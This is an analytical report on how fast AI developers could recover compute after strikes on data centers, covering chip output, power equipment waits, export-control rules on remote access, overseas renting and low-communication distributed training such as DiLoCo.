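On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to store state data on cloud computers abroad. After the invasion began, AWS sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian officials filled them with land registers, tax records and other files. AWS said it had helped move ten petabytes by June. A ten-gigabit-per-second link would have needed three months to carry that much, even without interruptions.

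The same method worked for a large business. PrivatBank, Ukraine's biggest bank, moved 270 applications and four petabytes of customer data from 3,500 servers to the cloud in under 45 days, according to AWS. This is one of the better measures of how long a big, complicated organization takes to move everything it runs. Careem moved in one night, but it was already an AWS customer and could use the same services in a different country. PrivatBank had to move off its own machines and adapt its programs to a new system.

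Microsoft reported that June that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted the Ukrainian government's data center. Ukraine's government kept working because its data was by then on machines across Europe. (News outlets that called Iran's attacks on AWS the first of their kind were therefore right only about the big commercial cloud companies.)

### A training project would have a harder move

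All of these were general-purpose sites that held databases, websites and office files. Nobody has bombed a large cluster of chips during a training run. An AI project would recover its data more easily than most of the customers in these cases. A bank's records change every second, but a training run can restart from the previous day's checkpoint and lose only a day's work. The 858 terabytes that burned in Daejeon are equivalent to about 25 full checkpoints of a model the size of Kimi K3.

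Finding new machines would be much harder for an AI project than it was for PrivatBank. PrivatBank needed the equivalent of 3,500 ordinary servers, and they didn't all have to be free at the same moment or sit in the same hall. Mistral's two-month run used 4,000 chips, which would fit in about 500 eight-chip servers. That is far fewer machines, but they have to be AI servers linked by a fast network, and the project needs nearly all of them before it can continue at the old speed. A cloud company might have 500 free AI servers and still be unable to host the project because they are scattered over 20 regions.

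AI chips are also less likely to be idle, because they are expensive and lose value quickly, so their owners try to keep them busy. Justin Copie, whose firm sells AWS services, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI computing capacity is. The world's AI clusters are therefore probably closer to the 97% case than to the 60% one, and a project that needed to move its training run would have to outbid someone already using the chips.

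Serving a finished model to customers is more like Careem's business. One server with eight recent chips can run a copy of Kimi K3, so a company could restart its service a few servers at a time, wherever it found them, and send users to whichever city had spare capacity. An AI company that lost a big site could have its chatbot working again within days, perhaps with slower answers and tighter limits on use, while its researchers were still looking for somewhere to resume training.

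## How fast can chips, buildings and power be replaced?

A project that can't rent enough machines has to buy new ones and find somewhere to put them. The world's factories now make as many AI chips in about ten days as the largest data center holds. The owner of a bombed site would almost always wait longer than that, because other customers have already bought the chips and a new site needs power equipment that can take years to arrive.

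### How many chips the world makes

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The total was about 16 million three months earlier, so they sold roughly 4 million in the last quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts that quarter's sales at about 4.5 million: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, a little over 220,000 each from AMD and Amazon, and 132,000 from Huawei.

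The total stock of AI computing capacity and the amount sold each quarter are both growing fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put the stock's growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's newer figure, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is 2.6-fold in a year. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Sales growth may be slowing further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between two generations of chips.

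If these rates hold through the end of 2026, the stock will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents. About 30 million of those will have been added that year, including 10 or 11 million in the last quarter (about 3.5 million a month). This is an extrapolation, but it fits the one large shipment figure from late in the year. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). That would be 22% to 25% of the extrapolated total for that quarter, and Google's share at the end of 2025 was 22%.

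A hypothetical site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would be about as large as any in the world in 2026. At the late-2026 rate of 3.5 million H100-equivalents a month, the world's factories make chips equal to that in nine or ten days. At the late-2025 rate, they would have needed more than three weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, so the true time for late 2026 is probably between one and two weeks.

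Losing an older site would matter much less. In September 2024 the largest data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and factories now make that many in about a day. Future sites will be larger, but chip production will probably grow too. Epoch AI expects the largest site at the start of 2028 to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Factories would make that many in less than two weeks if output kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

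### Why the owner would wait longer

Nobody keeps a large stock of unsold AI chips. Demand continues to outstrip supply (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026), and demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Large customers order many months ahead. The owner of a bombed site would be competing for chips with some of the richest companies in the world. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

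Chipmakers can't quickly make more chips, either. An advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make in large amounts. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already reserved everything it could make in 2026. A specialized factory then joins the memory and the processor on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work. Even with free capacity at every stage, turning a blank silicon wafer into a tested chip takes roughly four to six months. For the first few months after a strike, the owner can therefore only get chips that were already in production when it happened.

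Some of those chips would be its own. If the owner normally receives a tenth of world production, it would get about 350,000 H100-equivalents a month in late 2026 and could replace the 1.1 million in just over three months. It would have to postpone the expansion it had planned for those chips. It could also pay other customers for their places in the queue, which would cost more but let it continue some of its planned expansion.

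New chips can take weeks or months to put into use after they arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But CoreWeave was installing its chips in halls that were ready for them, and a bombed project might have no such hall.

A government could shorten the queue by ordering suppliers to serve one buyer first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has let the president make American companies fill certain orders before all others. The government used it during the Covid pandemic to speed up the supply of ventilators and vaccines. If a similar order gave the bombed project half of the world's production, the project would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 19 days. During that time, every other buyer would get half as many chips as it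 expected, including buyers in allied countries and those that run software for hospitals and banks.

American law has less force over the factories. Nvidia is an American company and would have to obey an order about its finished chips, but most of the production is in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have to agree before the factories changed what they make. Most of TSMC's business still comes from other products, such as chips for phones and ordinary computers, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026). TSMC could in principle move some of that capacity to AI, but the extra processors would take months to make and would be useless without extra memory and packaging. So in the first six months, a government can decide who gets the chips but can do little to increase the number.

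### Buildings and power

Build times for the largest AI sites vary widely, as the five examples in the table show. The dates on which chips started running come from Epoch AI, which relies heavily on satellite photographs, so a site may have started a few weeks before the date shown.

| Site | What was there before | Work began | First AI chips running | Later size, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
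| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Empty factory | Spring 2024 | By September 2024 | 200,000 by February 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Warehouse | March 2025 | By October 2025 | 1.1 million by July 2026 (projected) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Open land | June 2024 | By September 2025 | 1 million by November 2026 (projected) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Open land | December 2024 | After December 2026 (projected) | 3.7 million by January 2028 (projected) |
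| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Villages and open land | October 2023 | June 2025 | 81,000 by August 2026 |

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built both of the fastest sites and started each time with a building that already existed. It said it had Colossus 1 running in 122 days. It also avoided waiting for a full grid connection by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. On open land, builders in Texas took about 15 months to get the first chips running, and those in Louisiana will have taken at least two years.

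The shell of a building rarely delays a project. Meta has put AI servers in large weatherproof tents to save time. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had no AI chips running in September 2025 and the equivalent of 410,000 H100s four months later.

Power is harder to replace. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a site with 1.1 million would need 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so a replacement site could need less. To get that much power from the grid, the owner needs high-voltage lines, a substation and large transformers, which reduce the voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers usually build these transformers to order. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one in the United States at 128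 weeks, or nearly two and a half years.

An owner that wants to generate its own power would also have to wait for equipment. By late 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly all its production through 2028. Smaller turbines and gas engines are easier to find, which is why xAI used them, but they cost more to run. Typical waits for cooling equipment and backup generators in 2025 ranged from six months to two years.

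These waits are for a customer who places a new order and waits its turn. A company with ten sites under construction already has transformers, turbines and chillers on order for all of them, and it could send the next delivery to the site that needs it most. It might also find used equipment. Ukraine has repaired its grid after repeated Russian attacks partly with used transformers from other European countries. A government could also apply a priority order to this equipment, as it could to chips. So 128 weeks is closer to the longest wait a large American project should expect than to the usual one.

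A surviving grid connection would save the most time. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's densest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, said new large customers might wait up to seven years to connect. An operator rebuilding on a bombed site wouldn't face that wait if the site still had its lines and its contract with the power company.

A surviving shell saves less time than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026, nearly 15 months later. Epoch AI doesn't say why, but the towers were in place by March 2026 and a crane was still at work over the building. An owner with a sound building but no cooling equipment or chips could wait just as long.

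For a well-funded American owner in peacetime, the rebuild time depends mainly on how much of the power and cooling survives. If only the chips burned, the owner could probably have new ones running in three to six months. If the halls were gone but the grid connection still worked, Colossus 2 is the best guide, with about seven months to the first chips and 16 months to a million H100-equivalents. If nothing was left, the owner would need about two years, or closer to three if it needed new transformers and had none on order. These are guesses from sites that nobody was attacking. Amazon's experience in the Gulf suggests that a site within reach of the enemy would take longer.

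The owner might not rebuild on the same spot. A company that has another large hall nearly ready can put the replacement chips there, and the loss then delays its newest site. More than 60 very large AI data centers were operating or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

### When chips are scarce

China has plenty of power but too few chips, the opposite of the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of electricity supply that could help China narrow the gap in AI. China needs the extra power because Chinese chips use more. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, about twice what OpenAI's chips use.

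Horinger is Huawei's flagship AI site and one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Only three of the 60 or so large sites that Liang describes are in China.

Replacing the chips at a small site with 81,000 H100-equivalents would take less than two months of Huawei's entire output at its late-2025 rate of about 44,000 a month. Including imported chips gives a similar result. Chinese companies went from roughly 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times estimate in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, so they gained about 38,000 a month on average.

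But no single project gets all of Huawei's chips. A project that normally received a fifth of them would need nine months to replace 81,000 H100-equivalents. If China had a site with 1.1 million and lost it, Huawei would need more than two years to replace the chips, even using all of its output at the late-2025 rate. The world's output in late 2026 could replace them in ten days. Huawei's production is growing, so the actual wait would be shorter than two years, but still far longer than an American company's.

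The Chinese government could order Huawei to serve one project first, and would probably meet less resistance than an American government would. But it would find few uncommitted chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has already put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make. So the government can't gain much by stopping exports.

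The shortage is also unlikely to end soon. Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers increase production. But over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing methods by stacking circuits in layers, but its first AI chip of this kind won't arrive before 2030.

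Imports could change this faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States lets Nvidia sell China three million H200s in 2026. The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, so this would be three million H100-equivalents, more than China could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A supply-limited project's rebuild time therefore depends partly on what the United States and its allies will sell, and they would be unlikely to keep selling during a war with China. A project that expected an attack might buy extra chips while it could and store them elsewhere, but this expensive hardware would sit idle.

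An isolated project can't count on either kind of supply and would have to smuggle chips or make its own. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 97,000 H100s, slightly more than Horinger's capacity. Smuggling on this scale could therefore replace the chips at a medium-sized site, but an isolated state would probably get far fewer. It could repair the building and restore power within a year and still lack the chips to fill it.

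### If the chip factories were lost

Everything above assumes that chip factories keep working. If a war destroyed them, no bombed project could buy the chips it needed to recover, and even undamaged projects would stop growing.

TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the leading AI chips outside China, including Nvidia's, Google's, AMD's and Amazon's. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors of the time. Taiwan's share has since fallen a little because TSMC has begun advanced production in Arizona, but as of 2025 TSMC still sent the AI processors it made there to Taiwan for packaging.

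The Arizona factory also gives an idea of how long a replacement would take. TSMC announced it in May 2020, started building in 2021 and began volume production at the end of 2024. A less advanced TSMC factory in Japan took about two years and eight months to go from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production. TSMC had experienced staff from Taiwan at both sites, and nobody was trying to build a dozen other factories at the same time.

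After a large loss, chipmakers would all want the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has been selling fewer than 50 a year, so replacing 100 would take all of its production for more than two years. New factories then need a year or more to tune thousands of production steps before most of their chips work. The first replacement factory might be running after three or four years, but the industry would probably need more than five to regain its old output.

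Existing factories could replace some of the lost production. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but a chip designed for TSMC's production lines needs a year or more of rework before another company can make it. If some of TSMC's factories survived, TSMC could prioritize AI chips over phone and laptop chips. AI brings in only about a third of TSMC's revenue, so the company might be able to lose much of its capacity and still make as many AI chips as before, if the surviving lines were suitable and the memory and packaging plants were undamaged.

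The effect on AI would also differ from that of bombing a data center. New chips would stop arriving, but the existing stock would stay roughly the same size because chips last for several years. If the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold over the next year, the world would have 50 million at the end of that year instead of 130 million. The large American projects would lose the most growth because they depend heavily on new chips. They would still have far more compute than anyone else, and a government could reassign it.

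China makes its own AI processors, but its factories rely on foreign machines and materials. Stewart reports research by Epoch AI that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. An attacker would also cut off its own supply of chips for phones, cars and weapons, unless it had a large stockpile.

### Who pays

The chips for a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would cost about $34 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, though newer chips give more compute for the money. The industry spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, so $34 billion is less than two weeks of its spending, but that cost could still be a serious problem for a single owner.

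Standard commercial property insurance excludes damage from war. Owners can buy separate war cover, but insurers can usually cancel it at short notice or raise the price once fighting starts. An owner without war cover would still owe money on the destroyed chips but earn nothing from them. Anthropic's rental deal with xAI is worth up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, and a landlord that lost such a site would probably lose the rent as well.

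The biggest companies could once pay for almost everything from their own income, but now they also need lenders. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After one site was bombed, lenders and investors might demand higher interest, refuse to finance sites in the same region, or wait until the war was over. Developers in the Gulf have already had some financing trouble of this kind. A company with sites in many places could keep raising money for the safer ones, but a smaller company with one destroyed site might go bankrupt before its replacement chips arrived.

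Governments have covered losses from war and terrorism before when private insurers wouldn't. Britain set up a compulsory scheme in 1941 to pay for buildings that German bombs destroyed, and the United States created the War Damage Corporation the next year to insure property against enemy attack. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed in 2002 to pay a large part of insurers' losses from any future attack. That law doesn't cover most property losses in a war that Congress has declared, so covering data centers might require a new law.

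The United States or China could afford to rebuild even the largest site. The $34 billion cost is about 4% of what the United States spends on its military in a year. After a rival bombed its leading AI project, a government might well decide that the next one was worth more than that. It could pay in advance for chips, transformers and a better-protected building without waiting for investors to return, though it would probably want something in exchange, such as a say in who uses the chips. Money might matter less for an isolated state, which would still need someone willing to sell it the chips even if it had $34 billion to spend.

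## Could the work move to rented computers abroad or to scattered sites?

A project waiting for new chips could rent computers or spread its work over the smaller sites it has left. Either could restore part of its capacity within weeks. Renting depends mostly on whose side the cloud companies are on. Training a large model across scattered sites depends on the network links between them and on training methods, which have improved a good deal since 2023.

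### Chinese companies already rent abroad

The best-documented renters are Chinese, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but for years let Chinese companies rent them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. A B200 computes a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the deal covered about 34,000 H100-equivalents.

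ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has a larger arrangement in Malaysia. According to *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026), a cloud company called Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025 and then planned a Blackwell cluster for it. The press reported at the time that the cluster would have about 36,000 B200s. That would be equivalent to roughly 83,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's flagship site at Horinger. Tan says that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so companies already use rented sites for serious training.

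Nobody publishes the total amount of compute that Chinese companies rent. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates from press reports that they probably rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and cites an estimate of about a million from the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the compute that Chinese companies use at about 2.8 million. If these figures are roughly right, the companies rent between a quarter and a little over a third of what they use. Chips in other countries would survive an attack on data centers in China, but if the United States were the attacker, it could try to cut off access to the rented chips by law.

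### American rules since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, used to treat renting out a chip as different from exporting it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an opinion BIS gave in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. As late as May 2026, BIS was still focusing on who received the chips. It confirmed then that shipping advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country requires a license, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner.

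The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users.

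The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units to about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times. Data centers that work together as one system count as one, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by renting 500 H100s at each of ten linked sites.

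The rule also covers data centers that start serving Chinese companies after their chips have arrived. Those that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, or they may be unable to buy American chips later. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for those countries to buy chips.

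Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. Tan pointed out in May that a sale to a company operating there isn't an export, which leaves BIS with few ways to control who uses the chips remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority, by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November. Chinese developers could lose much of their foreign capacity in 2027 even without an attack, or keep most of it, depending on how many licenses BIS grants.

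### How much capacity is free?

King estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 are available for commercial rent. That figure excludes chips whose owners don't rent them and chips that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American developers. But it includes chips that other customers are already renting, and no public count exists of the unrented ones. If 3% of the 9 million were unrented, a bombed project could choose from 270,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of what the world's largest site holds, and they would be scattered across many buildings.

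Few contracts would end soon enough to help. Tan says customers in Southeast Asia have reserved much of the coming capacity for five to seven years. If every rental contract in the world lasted six years and the end dates were evenly spread, about 125,000 of the 9 million H100-equivalents would come free each month. The real number is probably much lower, because most of the chips are less than two years old and have years left on their first contracts. The project would usually have to pay an existing customer to leave, as Anthropic in effect did when it rented a whole data center from xAI.

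The unused chips would also have to be in the right place. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, renters of Nvidia's newest chips may face small allocations, queues, slow connections across borders and little freedom to change how the machines work. Some may be unable to run large training jobs at all.

A cluster the size of INF Tech's, which has 2,300 chips, would let a bombed project's engineers keep training substantial models, though not the one the project had been building. Tan judges that INF Tech's chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The Korean developers of A.X K2 planned to use fewer than a quarter as many chips for that model's 70-day training run. At the same efficiency, INF Tech's chips could finish the run in 16 days.

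### Who would serve a bombed project?

A large American project would rent mostly within the United States. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and all of them except Meta are major cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. After an attack on American soil, these providers would have strong commercial and patriotic reasons to help, and the government could order them to. Allied countries with large data centers would probably help too, but after Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites, some might reasonably worry about being attacked next.

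A Chinese project at war with the United States would have far fewer options. American cloud companies could close Chinese customers' accounts within hours. An independent data center owner in Malaysia or Indonesia might prefer to keep a good customer, but it would need Nvidia's cooperation to add or replace machines.

Nvidia can withdraw that cooperation quickly. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of sending chips on to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) cites a government statement that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

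Cloud companies have been slower to drop existing customers than to refuse new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon and Microsoft stopped taking new Russian cloud customers within two weeks, but some existing customers kept their services until 2024. A project that already had a contract might therefore keep access to its rented chips for a while, while one that started looking only after the strike might find none. But the United States wasn't fighting Russia, and it would probably act faster against a country it was fighting.

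Even fewer countries would host the work if the bombing enforced a treaty. In a war, each side has allies and some countries stay neutral, but under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States, China and most countries with large data centers would belong to the same coalition. If the coalition bombed a project for breaking the rules, a member that then rented it chips for the same work would also be breaking them.

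A member government would also find it hard to overlook the work, because the draft puts nearly all chips in monitored facilities. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but Tan notes that they technically can, and a treaty could require it. Countries outside the treaty would have few chips to offer. An isolated project could therefore expect to rent almost no computing power unless the strike itself split the coalition and a major member left.

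Even if a host is willing, the project may not want to rent its machines, because it would have to put its weights and code on them. Tan suggests that American intelligence agencies might be able to learn about Chinese developers through American cloud providers, so a Chinese project might prefer a slower site at home during a crisis.

### Why training needs fast links

The project may also have several smaller sites of its own, none big enough for the training run it has lost. These sites are hard to combine because of how ordinary training works.

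Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one suggested correction for each weight. The groups average their gradients and apply the result before any of them starts the next step. A step may take only a few seconds, so the groups have to exchange these very long lists often. A large model needs more memory than one chip has, so the chips within a group divide the model among themselves and exchange partial results many times during each step. That traffic is so heavy that each group normally has to stay within one site, but the gradients can travel between sites if the link is fast enough.

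In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that sends much less data between sites. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes its purpose as training on "islands" of computers with poor connections between them. All the sites start with the same weights. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps, then subtracts the starting weights from its new ones to get its total correction. The sites exchange and average their corrections, a second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, and every site begins again from the result.

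For example, suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each gradient takes up 200 gigabytes. The link between the sites carries 10 gigabits per second each way, so an exchange takes 160 seconds. Each training step takes ten seconds. In ordinary training, the sites would exchange gradients after every step, and the chips would be idle 94% of the time. If the sites exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the chips would work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and be busy 97% of the time. Over 500 steps, each site would send 200 gigabytes instead of 100 terabytes.

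The saving is the same for a larger model, but it may not be enough. At two bytes per weight, a correction for a model the size of Kimi K3 is 5.6 terabytes. Sending it over the same link takes 75 minutes, so the sites would wait that long after every 83 minutes of training. A link of 100 gigabits per second would cut the wait to seven and a half minutes.

Newer versions compress the corrections or send them while training continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites keep training with slightly different weights, so they spend less time waiting for one another. In its experiments, the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo, or nearly as well, and broken connections disrupted training less. But the more the sites' weights differ, the more likely training is to become unstable.

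### What distributed training has achieved

In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. It reported that the chips ran at 96% of their normal rate when all were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world. The largest finished model of this kind by spring 2026 was probably Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. Participants with rented or borrowed servers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and its developers reported that about 94% of the time was spent on useful work.

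Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tried to stop a problem at one site from holding up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes their method, which lets each site work at its own pace. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training needed 236 times less bandwidth than the ordinary method, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center.

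If one site fails, the run loses only the work that site has done since the last exchange. A project already training this way at four equal sites could lose one to a strike and continue at three-quarters of its earlier speed. The method also allows sites with different generations of chips to work together. That would help a project using whatever chips it had left, because Chinese developers have had trouble training efficiently on mixtures of different Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

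Even if the chips stay busy, the model may learn less from each step. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google tested this in 2025 on models with up to 10 billion weights. DiLoCo's disadvantage shrank as the models grew, and in some settings it did better than ordinary training. It did worse as the number of separate groups increased, so four large sites are better than forty small ones with the same total number of chips.

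Nobody has published a frontier model trained over slow links. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Compute had been growing about twentyfold a year for the internet runs and about fivefold for frontier runs, so the internet runs would catch up in about five years if both trends continued. But the internet runs have been small mainly because their organizers had few chips, so they are a poor guide to what a government or a big company could do with several large sites.

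Another Epoch AI study from 2025 is closer to that situation. It describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over about two dozen American sites, with nearly 5,000 kilometers of fiber-optic network between them. The run would need more than five times the power that all of OpenAI's compute used at the end of that year. Epoch AI concluded that this was feasible without a large increase in cost or training time. Nobody has built such a system, and a bombed project couldn't count on having the network ready.

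Some companies already have part of what they would need to spread training across sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers in 2023, using its own fast network and ordinary training methods. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* mentions reports that Chinese developers also train models across several data centers, but gives no sizes or results.

Wildeford and Delaney don't estimate how much decentralized training would help a bombed project. Suppose a project loses its main site, with 300,000 chips, and still has ten sites with 20,000 each. If it can train at only one site at a time, its largest run shrinks from 300,000 chips to 20,000. If it can use all ten together with a 15% loss of efficiency, it has the equivalent of 170,000. The efficiency loss matters much less than the number of chips that survive. An isolated project that had only one site would have no surviving sites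 to combine.

The change would also take time, because engineers would have to adapt the training software, find settings that worked and confirm that the model was still learning properly. It might take a few weeks if the project had practiced, or months if it had never tried. These are guesses, since nobody has had to do it in an emergency.

### What comes back first

Much of an AI project's work, such as serving customers and running small experiments, doesn't need a large site. The project could serve customers from one group of servers and run experiments on another, in different cities or countries, without a fast link between them.

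Part of the later training can be spread out too. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model can attempt the practice tasks almost anywhere and send back the results, which are small files. A central group of chips uses these results to update the weights. Sending out the new version takes only minutes over a fast link. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way in 2025, using computers around the world.

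Suppose a project finds 100,000 B200s at 50 sites, with 2,000 at each. It could run its models again within days and start most of its smaller experiments soon afterward. Each site could also train a model like A.X K2 in under three weeks. But the project couldn't train its next frontier model until it got the 50 sites to work together or found a large site.

The project would also have to put off some of its most valuable experiments. Some new methods, as the transformer did, show their full value only in large training runs. Researchers with small clusters could test such a method, but they might see only a slight improvement and drop it, or have to wait for a larger cluster to find out how good it was.

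## How much delay do the calculations give?

A strike can destroy only existing chips, and most of the chips that a fast-growing project will use in two years haven't been made yet. A single attack on data centers therefore delays a project much less than the share of chips destroyed might suggest, unless it also cuts off new supply. A simple formula shows this. More detailed models also account for improvements in AI methods, AI systems that do research, and government action. Their results depend heavily on how much progress AI could make with the surviving chips.

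### A formula for the lag

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows at a steady rate g. If it has 100 units today, it will have 100 × e^(gt) after t years. If a strike destroys a share f of today's stock and new chips keep arriving on the old schedule, the country will instead have 100 × (e^(gt) − f) after t years, because it is missing only the destroyed chips.

Without the strike, the country would have reached a stock of that size somewhat earlier. The time between the two dates is the lag, d. Setting e^(g(t − d)) equal to e^(gt) − f and solving for d gives:

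d = −ln(1 − f × e^(−gt)) / g

The lag is longest on the day of the strike, then shrinks toward zero because the loss stays the same size while the stock keeps growing.

Emberson estimates that the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. At that rate, a country that lost 90% of its chips would be 23 months behind on the day of the strike, three months behind a year later and one month behind after two years. But growth has slowed since 2023, and the capacity added each quarter now doubles only every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually double every nine months too. The table uses a nine-month doubling time unless otherwise noted.

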